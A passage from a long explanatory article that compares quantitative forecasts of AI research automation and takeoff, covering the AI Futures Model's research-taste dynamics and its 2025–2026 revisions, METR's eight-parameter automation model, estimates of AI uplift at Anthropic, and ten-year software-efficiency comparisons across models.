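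A more serious complaint was that nobody knows what a horizon of several years means. Longer projects involve more detail and more feedback from other people, so an AI with a three-year horizon might replace someone on a three-year project or might only need less supervision. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was far more than coding automation should require. The team said it had wanted to set the requirement in other ways too, but ran out of time before the launch.

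### Acceleration through taste alone

Suppose AI has taken over all research, and coding labour and computation both stop growing. Experiment throughput is then constant, and research effort rises only as taste improves. Let m be the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, effective compute is proportional to S, so taste is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the growth equation gives:

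growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − φ)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than φ, that is, if taste doubles more often per doubling of effective compute than the difficulty of research does. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

Taste doubles each time S grows by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that interval the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(1 − φ/m), so each doubling of taste takes 2^(φ/m − 1) times as long as the one before. At Lifland's central values:

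2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the April 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 30% less time than the one before. The team attributes most of the difference to its new estimate of how fast taste improves, since its estimate of research difficulty is still fairly favourable to acceleration.

Under Lifland's settings, 38% of simulations met the condition for acceleration, and 17% accelerated at least as sharply as the April 2025 forecast. A simulation that fails the condition can still have a short takeoff, because the full model includes growth in computation and further improvements in coding, which the condition leaves out. The step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence takes about five years in the median simulation, less than three years in 43% of simulations, and less than one year in 26%.

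*On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an earlier case for self-improving research taste, similarly argues that even if taste can't sustain its own acceleration, its gains add to those from faster thinking, more copies and better coordination, and the total might cross the threshold.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with plentiful AI labour might also switch to research that needs less compute.

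One commenter argued that research taste is accumulated experience of which experiments pay off, rather than a general ability. Researchers build it up by seeing results, and it becomes less useful as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow the growth of taste as well as the experiments themselves. The model makes taste depend only on effective compute, so it would overstate how much taste can improve despite the shortage. Textbooks and interviews with experts might give AI a head start, but they wouldn't keep its taste up to date.

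### What the results depend on

The date of the Automated Coder depends most on how sharply the horizon curve bends upwards, meaning how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. The current doubling time and the required horizon matter next most. Switching to an exponential trend, which has no bend, moved Kokotajlo's model date from 2029 to 2034 with his other parameters unchanged. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030.

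The time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly taste improves. Several other inputs could also stretch it beyond six and a half years:

- the 2024 rate of software progress
- the loss from having less experiment compute
- the gain from unlimited coding labour
- the gap in taste between the best and the median researcher
- how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives
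- how far beyond a superhuman researcher AI must go to match experts in every field

One commenter noticed that the bend in the horizon curve also affected takeoff, although horizons are supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder is reached. Removing the bend lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4. To test this, the team delayed the Automated Coder to about the end of 2039, first by nearly removing the bend and then by lengthening the doubling time instead. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases, probably because a later start puts it in a period when computation is growing more slowly.

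The model therefore links late arrival with slow takeoff. The team also assumed that fast improvement in coding tends to come with fast improvement in taste, which links short timelines with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo isn't sure that late arrival means slow takeoff, because companies would have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

### Why the dates moved after April 2025

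With Lifland's median parameters and an upward-bending horizon curve, the April 2025 model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model gave December 2031. The team breaks down the five-year difference approximately as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speedup from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as a research input | 1 year |
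| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |

The two-year change comes from two problems in the April model. It didn't account for research getting harder as software improves, and it assumed that AI would speed up research a great deal well before it could do all the coding. The interpolation error described earlier explains about half of the second problem, and the forecasters' choice of curve explains the rest. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new data, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected.

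Lifland's model date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for possible data shortages, since the model assumes that data will keep pace with algorithms. Kokotajlo also added a year to his model's date, moving it to 2030. He said he was mostly deferring to the model, although his intuition was still that events would unfold as in AI 2027, but a year or two later.

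### Revisions up to August 2026

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

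The November row is for a more advanced milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the December medians as late 2029 and early 2032, which are slightly earlier than the dates in the original post.

In April 2026, after METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

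In December, Kokotajlo had still thought growth would more likely than not slow within two years, because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly.

Both forecasters also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Continuing at that rate would put the scenario's takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July the forecasters' estimate was 75%. The takeoff projection doesn't depend on the model's equations, but it assumes that progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even as that pace rises steeply.

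In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

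| Assumption | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32x | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4x | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | Spring 2030 |

The required level matters much less for uplift than it did for horizons. Going from a one-year horizon to a 125-year one takes about seven doublings, or 31 months at a 4.5-month doubling time, whereas the two values for required uplift are reached only four months apart. The weak point is the estimate of current uplift. The 4x estimate comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04x estimate is the bottom of the range in a METR study, which probably underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

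All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, which also feed into the same model of research and computation. AI Futures acknowledges that its forecasters could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

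The August version was also the first to allow for the training needed to apply software improvements. That slowed takeoff, but the forecasters' estimates for taste went the other way. A forthcoming evaluation of AI's research taste persuaded Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast it improves, and influenced the estimates that Halstead was making for the first time. Kokotajlo's was already higher than either. The last two columns below apply the taste-only condition to their parameters, assuming that all three use Lifland's difficulty exponent of 0.315:

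| Forecaster | Rate of taste improvement | Best researcher relative to median | m/φ | Each doubling of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December | 2.1 | 3.7x | 0.79 | 21% longer |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4x | 0.91 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35x | 1.13 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4x | 1.19 | 11% shorter |

(The rates appear to be in standard deviations of human taste per year of AI progress at the recent pace, which is the unit that fits the figure of 0.248.)

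The threshold of 1 is near the middle of the team's estimates. A reader commented on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts hadn't converged even as the predicted dates approached. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

### METR's estimate and the November revision

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that the AI 2027 scenario reaches five months later. Under their August model, the probability of this was below 4% even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets.

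The throughput equation helps explain the surprise. If software accounts for 64% of progress, as the growth rates above imply, a 1.7x overall speedup requires software to improve about 2.1 times as fast. At the December central values, achieving this through coding alone would take more than 100 times as much coding labour. Even if AI also had the taste of a median researcher, it would take nearly 60 times as much. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of only 4x in the spring. Either labour relieves the compute bottleneck more than the central values assume, or AI's taste is already better than a median researcher's, or METR's estimate is too high.

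Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameter distributions and selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In the median selected simulation, AI matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. When they also required simulations to match a 1.2x speedup in May 2026, the date was later, because AI's contribution would then have been growing more slowly than in most of the simulations they first selected.

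They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
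| Trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered date deserves less weight than the others. Filtering keeps only the small share of the original simulations in which unusual combinations of parameters produce a large speedup by late 2026. If the model's error comes from something it leaves out, those simulations match the present for the wrong reason and may predict later progress poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in both the parameters and the equations but reached no strong conclusion.

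Their own forecasts are later than the filtered model's. As of 10 November 2026, all of them expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

### Responses to the November revision

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a large change to his forecast of when AI will automate its own research and a moderate one to his forecast of what happens afterwards. AI labour has apparently doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest bottleneck views, such as the 2x ceiling that an elasticity of 0.5 would imply. But the shortage could still appear at higher speeds, where he had always thought it most plausible. He also noted that many algorithmic gains may depend on ever larger training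 runs, which the AI Futures Model, with its single S, can't represent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially accepted most of METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He suspects that growth in experiment compute is an important cause of the acceleration. If so, AI would account for less of the acceleration, and the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used for filtering would be too high.

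Naam's comparison with real work inside OpenAI and Google was unfavourable to benchmark trends, and more so to the original AI 2027 scenario. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' own. This counts against forecasts that use benchmark horizons to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. It counts less against the November forecasts, which mostly start from reported or estimated effects on research.

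The model's complexity seems to be a smaller problem than its inputs, since METR found that simplifying the model changed its conclusions fairly little. Tadepalli's other objection is to the final step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The model treats this step as a continuation of the same progress, but people who expect long timelines often think AI will need slow-to-collect data from outside AI research. METR's report is about one company's AI research, so it is not evidence against their view.

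## February 2026: METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa built a smaller version of the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours, and METR published it as a research note. The smaller model forecasts when AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research and development.

Kwa's main complaint about the larger model was its sensitivity to time horizons. According to METR, changing how sharply the horizon curve bends upwards could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle how sharp the bend is. His model starts from uplift, the factor by which AI already speeds up researchers, and doesn't use time horizons.

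He also left out several other parts of the larger model:

- **Full coding automation.** In Kwa's model the automated share of research approaches 100% but never gets there.
- **Research taste.** Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning that coding involves, and ignores superhuman taste. This removes about six parameters.
- **Substitution between tasks.** Extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another.

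These omissions make the forecast more conservative, but raising the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 0.87 in the AI Futures Model to 1 makes it less conservative.

### The equations

In the notation used so far, the model is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ

f/(1 − f) = (C × S/E)^v

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly progress responds to labour and to compute.

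The first equation is the usual growth equation, with labour divided by 1 − f. As in Davidson's model, people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. The model assumes AI does its own tasks fast enough that they never delay the others.

In the second equation, the fraction of tasks automated, f, rises with effective compute, C × S. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, f follows an S-shaped curve. Once f is high, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about the same fraction of the remaining human work.

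### The parameter ranges

Kwa calls the values educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around.

| Parameter | Value or range | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5x a year | Halving time of 5.2 months |
| Share of research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% | 1.3 to 2 times as much labour per remaining task |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute |
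| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 | Doubling both inputs makes progress 1.7 to 2 times as fast |
| Labour's share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.07 to 1.27 times as fast |
| φ | 0.3 to 1 | Each doubling of S cuts the growth that the same research produces by 19% to 50% |
| Human labour, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year | 8 times as much by 2029 |
| Compute, C | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 | 18 times as much by 2029 |

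The parallel-effort exponent λ is α + ζ, so r = λ/φ lies between 0.8 and 3.3, and is 1.4 at the midpoints of the parameter ranges. The midpoint value is above the threshold of 1, but it holds only if labour and compute grow together. The returns to labour alone, α/φ, range from 0.1 to 1.2, and are 0.33 at the midpoints.

Better software also doesn't raise labour in proportion here. With people and chips fixed and most research automated, labour per remaining task grows as S^v, which gives:

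growth rate of S = constant × S^(αv − φ)

Progress accelerates only if αv exceeds φ. The largest αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the smallest φ is 0.3, so no simulation can produce a software-only acceleration. Kwa attributes this to the form of the automation curve and the absence of taste, but the equations allow acceleration with a larger α or v.

The range for 1/v matters a great deal but is based on little evidence. Kwa suggested a rough check in a discussion of the model. If AI did at most 20% of research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the logarithm of f/(1 − f) rose by at least 0.88. If effective compute grew 13x over that year, as it does in the model, 1/v would be 2.9 or less. That would exclude the slowest part of the range, but both percentages are also guesses.

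### Results

The note's summary gives late 2032 as the median date for more than 99% automation, but its list of findings gives mid-2032. In most simulations, software efficiency rises by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million (100 million in the list) by 2035, and research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000.

The model is small enough to work through by hand. With every parameter at the midpoint of its range, and compute growing 2x in 2029, AI passes 99% in early 2033:

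| Start of year | Research automated | Compute | Research output | S | Yearly growth of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 38% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5x |
| 2029 | 89% | 18 | 16 | 83 | 4.3x |
| 2032 | 98% | 140 | 100 | 2,500 | 2.7x |
| 2035 | 99.6% | 950 | 590 | 44,000 | 2.5x |

Research output here means everything in the first equation that comes from labour and compute. By 2035 it is 590 times its 2026 level, yet software is improving more slowly than in 2026. The 44,000-fold rise in S makes further progress about 1,000 times as hard, which outweighs the increase in research output. Even 2.5x a year still compounds to an enormous improvement over the nine years.

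Most of the 590-fold rise in research output comes from compute, which contributes a factor of 112, compared with 1.8 from hiring and 3 from automation. AI has by then multiplied labour per remaining task by nearly 180 since 2026, but at the midpoint value of α, 0.21, this raises research output only threefold. If AI sped up research no more than it did in January 2026, the 99% date would be autumn 2033, about nine months later. The forecast therefore depends mainly on growth in compute, although the model is usually described as a model of automation.

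### Sensitivity

METR's sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter at a time and samples the others. The difficulty exponent and the speed of automation have the largest effects. At φ = 0.9 the median date is 2034, and the median passes 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. Labour's share matters little, because lowering it gives more weight to compute, which is also growing fast.

The note gives a single path for compute growth rather than a range. The table below varies it along with the other inputs, again starting from the midpoints.

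| Change | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | Early 2033 |
| φ of 0.3 or 1 | Early 2030 or mid-2035 |
| 1/v of 1.5 or 4.2 | Late 2028 or early 2038 |
| 50% or 25% of research automated in January 2026 | Early 2032 or spring 2034 |
| Software growing 3x a year in January 2026 instead of 5x | Mid-2033 |
| Compute growth halved from 2029 (in orders of magnitude) | Late 2035 |
| Compute growth halved from 2026 | Early 2040 |

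Changing the starting rate of software progress, which dominates simpler forecasts, moves the automation date by only a few months. If software has improved less, the next improvements are easier to find, so growth soon returns to the pace that research input can sustain. Slower compute growth delays automation more, because it both slows research and directly slows the growth of effective compute.

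Kwa's boldest claim is that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His examples of a wall include compute and hiring slowing around 2030 with no new breakthrough. The claim is more modest than it sounds, because a moderate slowdown in chip purchases would use up most of the margin before 2036.

### Limitations and responses

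The model leaves out superhuman taste and feedback from the wider economy. Kwa would have liked to test it on data from before 2026, but there was too little automation before 2025 for the test to be informative. He doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

A member of the AI Futures team thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was more uncertain overall than the model's output implied. The critic also doubted that uplift would narrow the forecast much more than time horizons do, because there was so little evidence about current uplift or its trend. They agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better starting point by the end of 2026.

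Uplift was already getting harder to measure. Randomized trials estimate it by comparing how long developers take with and without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this method unreliable, partly because developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

Another commenter made labour and compute harder to substitute for each other in the model, expecting this to be crucial, but found that it delayed the date by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered more. Kwa agreed about the curve, which he had made S-shaped because that was the simplest option, and asked for ideas on how to measure it. A third commenter was uneasy that the model, like most others, leaves out the supply of data.

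### Evidence from Anthropic

Kwa returned to uplift in July 2026 but had listed no revised version of the model by early November. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. Under the simplest model, the eightfold increase in code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

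The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are poor substitutes. Researchers would then spend less time coding, so to produce eight times as much code they would have to code much more than eight times as fast. That would free a lot of time for other work.

A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. Kwa settled on about 2.5x to allow for wordier code and code that is barely useful. His colleague Nate Rush thought he relied too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has almost no value, real output has risen only 2.7-fold, and the same formula gives 1.6x.

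Kwa's 2.5x means researchers do everything 2.5 times as fast, while the February model expresses the gain as extra workers. The AI Futures Model treats four times as many workers as equivalent to doubling everyone's speed. By that conversion, 2.5x equals about six times as many workers, or 84% automation. The midpoint run is at 48% automation in July 2026 and reaches 84% in mid-2028. Restarting it from 84% would bring the date of 99% automation forward to about early 2030.

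In November, METR published the assessment of Anthropic that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. A small team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the central estimate of a doubled pace ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

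Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so software must improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour speedup must be the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12x.

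Kwa's February parameter ranges can't produce a speedup this large. Lifland and colleagues put AI's own contribution at 1.7x, which requires software to improve about 2.1 times as fast. In the midpoint run, AI makes software research only 1.2 times as productive by November 2026. Setting every parameter to the end of its range that most favours AI raises this to 1.9x. To get 2.1x at the midpoint value of α, AI would already have to be doing 97% of research, which the run doesn't reach until 2031. The lower estimate of 1.4x would require only about 85% automation, close to the figure from Kwa's July estimate.

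If the higher estimate is right, some of the parameters need to change. Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links that correspond roughly to v, α and φ. He now thinks that each gain in capability adds much more research labour than he had believed, which suggests a higher v. He only slightly changed his views on how much labour raises research effort and how much effort raises capability. A higher v would mostly bring the date forward. An α above 0.45 would also let software progress accelerate without more chips, if Kwa's other parameters were at the favourable ends of their ranges.

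## The same ten years under each model's assumptions

Each model can be used to calculate software efficiency, S, at the start of 2035, given that S is 1 at the start of 2025. The first comparison assumes that AI gives researchers no more help than it did at the start of 2025, and that research input stays constant in models whose rule for S requires it.

A three-year halving time, which Cotra used for two of her anchors, gives 2^(10/3), or about 10x, over ten years if it stays fixed. A constant rate of 3x a year gives 3¹⁰, or about 59,000x.

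For the models that use the growth equation, constant research input gives:

S = (1 + φ × g × t)^(1/φ)

Here φ is the difficulty exponent, t is the number of years, and g is the starting continuous growth rate (1.1 for 3x a year). In *GATE*, φ is 0.32 and g is 0.7, so S after ten years is 3.24^3.125, or about 39x. The cap slows growth during those years and lowers the result to about 24x.

Those figures use *GATE*'s own constant, which assumes the 70% starting rate is continuously compounded, so the starting pace is 2x a year. Reading the 70% as 1.7x a year would give 22x without the cap and 15x with it. The uncertainty about φ matters more, because the lower value implied by the online documentation would give about 180x without the cap and 60x with it.

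The starting rates come from different years, but the table applies all of them from 2025. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives a rate for January 2026, and the AI Futures Model's rate is for 2024.

| Rule | Starting rate per year | Ten-year gain, constant research | Ten-year gain with AI help or more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, three-year halving time | 1.26x | 10x | 10x |
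| Fixed rate of 3x | 3x | 59,000x | 59,000x |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 1.3x | 4x | 16x |
| *GATE* | 2x | 39x (24x with cap) | 130x (with cap) |
| Davidson and Houlden | 4x | 63x | 20 million x |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 11x | 900x | 1.6 million x |
| METR, midpoint values | 5x | 43x | 1,000x to 10 million x |

A fixed rate of 3x a year compounds to 59,000x over the ten years. With constant research, all the growth-equation models end far below that, although three of them start faster than 3x a year. The AI Futures Model starts at 11x a year, but its ten-year total is 65 times smaller than the fixed-rate total.

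The Davidson figure assumes no penalty for parallel work. The 63x figure for Davidson and Houlden comes from applying their difficulty exponent to human research, which their simulations don't cover. The calculation also converts their software measure, which doubles every three months, into training efficiency, which doubles every six months.

### Adding AI help

The last column of the table is less comparable than the one before it, because the models add different things.

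**Davidson's takeoff model.** The 16x gain is based on the assumption that human research keeps growing at its old pace. AI adds little by 2035 because the median simulation doesn't reach full automation until 2043. For the ten years ending at full automation, interpolating between Davidson's published doubling times gives a gain of at least 2,000x, nearly all of it in the last five years.

In **GATE**, AI affects software research only by making the world richer. The 130x figure applies if research spending is 1,000 times the default, or $5 trillion a year, for the whole decade.

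**Davidson and Houlden's** ten years start when AI takes over all the research, not in 2025. In the median run, software starts 11 orders of magnitude below its cap. It covers about half that distance in the first two years and two-thirds, or about 7 orders of magnitude, after ten.

**The AI Futures Model.** The 1.6 million x figure is for an artificial case in which AI does all the research from the first day, with no initial jump in speed and no growth in chips or coding labour. Only AI's taste then improves, so the difference between the difficulty and taste exponents (0.315 − 0.248 = 0.067) replaces φ in the formula. The figure is too high because the calculation leaves out the model's limit on taste.

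In this model, even without AI help, S would rise about a billionfold in ten years if chips and staff kept growing fast enough to raise research effort 1.9x a year. However, the model projects that growth in chips and staff will slow.

**METR's model.** The range is METR's own and covers the nine years to 2035. At the midpoints of the parameter ranges, S rises about 44,000-fold. If automation stays at its January 2026 level, S rises about 11,000-fold. If staff and chips also stay constant, it rises 37-fold. So in this model, adding staff and chips raises S about 300-fold, and further automation raises it another fourfold.

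### The forecast that has no S

The April 2025 AI 2027 takeoff forecast can't go in the table without an added assumption, because it measures progress in years of human-only research. It also covers about one year of calendar time, not ten.

Converting the forecast's elevenfold growth in cumulative research effort into a gain in S requires a value for r. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the forecast used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. Both values count doublings of the progress multiplier. If S doubled whenever the multiplier did, the gain in S would be about 770x with 2.77 and 42x with 1.56.

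### The assumptions side by side

The table below leaves out Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which has the same structure as Cotra's, and the time-horizon forecast, whose trend mixes software with computation. The input for each r is in brackets after it. Values of r with different inputs are not comparable.

| Model | Starting rate per year | Cap on S | Research input | r | Treatment of scale | Headline result depends most on |
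|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.2x to 1.4x | 10² to 10⁵ | None | None | S independent of scale | Training requirement |
| Davidson's takeoff model | 1.3x | 10¹² | Human and AI labour, experiment compute | 1.25 (research effort) | S independent of scale | Training requirement |
| *GATE* | 1.7x to 2x | 10⁴ | Money | 0.44 (money) | S independent of scale | Training requirement |
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Not stated | None | Human-only years, divided by a multiplier | 2.77, then 1.56 (research effort, for the multiplier and not S) | None | Human-only years and multipliers |
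| Davidson and Houlden | 4x | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ after full automation | AI labour, with fixed experiment compute | 1.2 (labour) | r lowered because hardware stops growing | Initial speedup and r |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 11x | None on S, but a limit on taste | Experiments × taste | 3.2 (research effort after penalties) | S independent of scale | Bend in the horizon curve for the date, taste for takeoff |
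| METR | 5x | None | Human labour, automation, compute | 1.4 (labour and compute together) | S independent of scale | Difficulty exponent and speed of automation |

The values of r seem to disagree by a factor of seven, from 0.44 to 3.2, but most of that comes from the units. A fairer comparison is how many times S doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of both labour and experiment compute:

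- Davidson's takeoff model: about 1.25.
- Davidson and Houlden: 1.2. Their exponents give 2.4 in their own unit, and two of those doublings make one doubling of training efficiency.
- METR's model: 1.4.
- The AI Futures Model: between 1.6 and 2.1, because the penalties reduce a doubling of labour to 0.5 doublings of effort and a doubling of experiment compute to 0.65.

*GATE* isn't directly comparable with the models in this list, but its r for labour, before the conversion to money, is also 1.25. This agreement is not strong evidence that the values are right, since several of the models use the same studies by Epoch AI. It does mean that the models differ less in how research turns into software progress than in how fast software is improving now and how quickly research input will grow. If labour and experiment compute both doubled every year, software progress under the four rules in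 the list would settle at between 2.3x and 4.2x a year.

Only one model accounts for scale, and it does so through r. Lifland's rough notes from May 2025, *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, adjust the rate instead. Lifland started from about 4x a year and raised it by a third, measured in orders of magnitude, to 6.3x to account for improvements that help more in larger training runs. Lifland also forecast that growth in training compute will fall from 4.5x to 1.55x a year by 2031. If the added third shrank in proportion, the rate would drop to about 4.6x.

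A model with small software gains can still predict an early date. *GATE* has one of the slowest software rules, but according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it predicts with its median parameters that AI will be able to do everything in 2034, because its planner buys so many chips. In most simulations of the AI Futures Model, by contrast, software accounts for more than half of the progress. Epoch AI itself considers *GATE*'s numerical predictions much less reliable than the general patterns it produces, so the 2034 date deserves little weight.

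### Changing the rate and changing the rule

The models differ mainly in their starting rate and their rule. The next table varies these separately, with a row for each starting rate and a column for each rule. None of the figures includes a cap or AI help.

| Starting rate | Fixed rate | φ = 0.32, research effort grows 1.42x a year | φ = 0.32, constant research | φ = 0.8, constant research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
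| 1.3x a year | 14x | 890x | 7x | 4x |
| 3x a year | 59,000x | 59,000x | 110x | 17x |
| 11x a year | 26 billion x | 640,000x | 850x | 43x |

With a fixed rate, the ten-year gain depends only on the starting rate, and raising that rate from 1.3x to 11x a year multiplies the gain by nearly two billion. With constant research, the same change multiplies it by about 130 if φ is 0.32 and by only 10 if φ is 0.8, because a faster start uses up the easy improvements sooner. At φ = 0.32, progress that begins at 3x a year slows to under 1.3x a year by the end of the decade.

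In the middle row, all four rules start at today's pace of 3x a year, but their results differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after ten years. The first two columns match because 1.42x annual growth in research effort keeps progress at exactly 3x a year when φ is 0.32. A forecaster who extrapolates 3x a year implicitly assumes this growth, which multiplies effort by 34 over ten years.

The second column is less sensitive to the starting rate than the first because its growth moves towards 3x a year whether it starts above or below that rate. Ten years is too short to eliminate the effect of the starting rate.

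Whether the rate or the growth rule matters more depends on the models being compared. The gap between Cotra and a fixed rate of 3x comes entirely from the rate, while the gap between a fixed rate of 3x and *GATE* comes from both. Lowering the fixed rate to *GATE*'s 2x cuts the ten-year gain about 58-fold, to about 1,000x, and switching to *GATE*'s growth rule cuts it another 26-fold, to 39x.

### When a cap matters

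If software improves at a fixed rate until it hits the cap and then stops, a cap of 4 OOM matters within ten years only if the rate is above 2.5x a year, and a cap of 10 OOM only if it is above 10x. At 3x a year, software reaches the lower cap in 8.4 years and the higher one in 21 years. At 11x a year, it reaches them in 3.8 and 9.6 years.

With constant research, software doesn't get close to either cap. Starting from 3x a year with φ at 0.32, a gain of 4 OOM takes 51 years. But *GATE* slows progress well before the cap, so there the cap has an effect even when software never gets near it. All the cases below start at 3x a year:

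| Growth rule | How the cap works | No cap | 10 OOM | 4 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Hard stop | 59,000x | 59,000x | 10,000x |
| Fixed rate | Gradual slowing, as in *GATE* | 59,000x | 6,200x | 610x |
| Constant research, φ = 0.32 | Hard stop | 110x | 110x | 110x |
| Constant research, φ = 0.32 | Gradual slowing, as in *GATE* | 110x | 82x | 52x |

At the fixed rate with a 4 OOM cap, replacing a hard stop with gradual slowing reduces progress over the ten years by more than raising the cap to 10 OOM would increase it. The shape of the slowdown is at least as uncertain as the height of the cap, but forecasters have argued far less about the shape.

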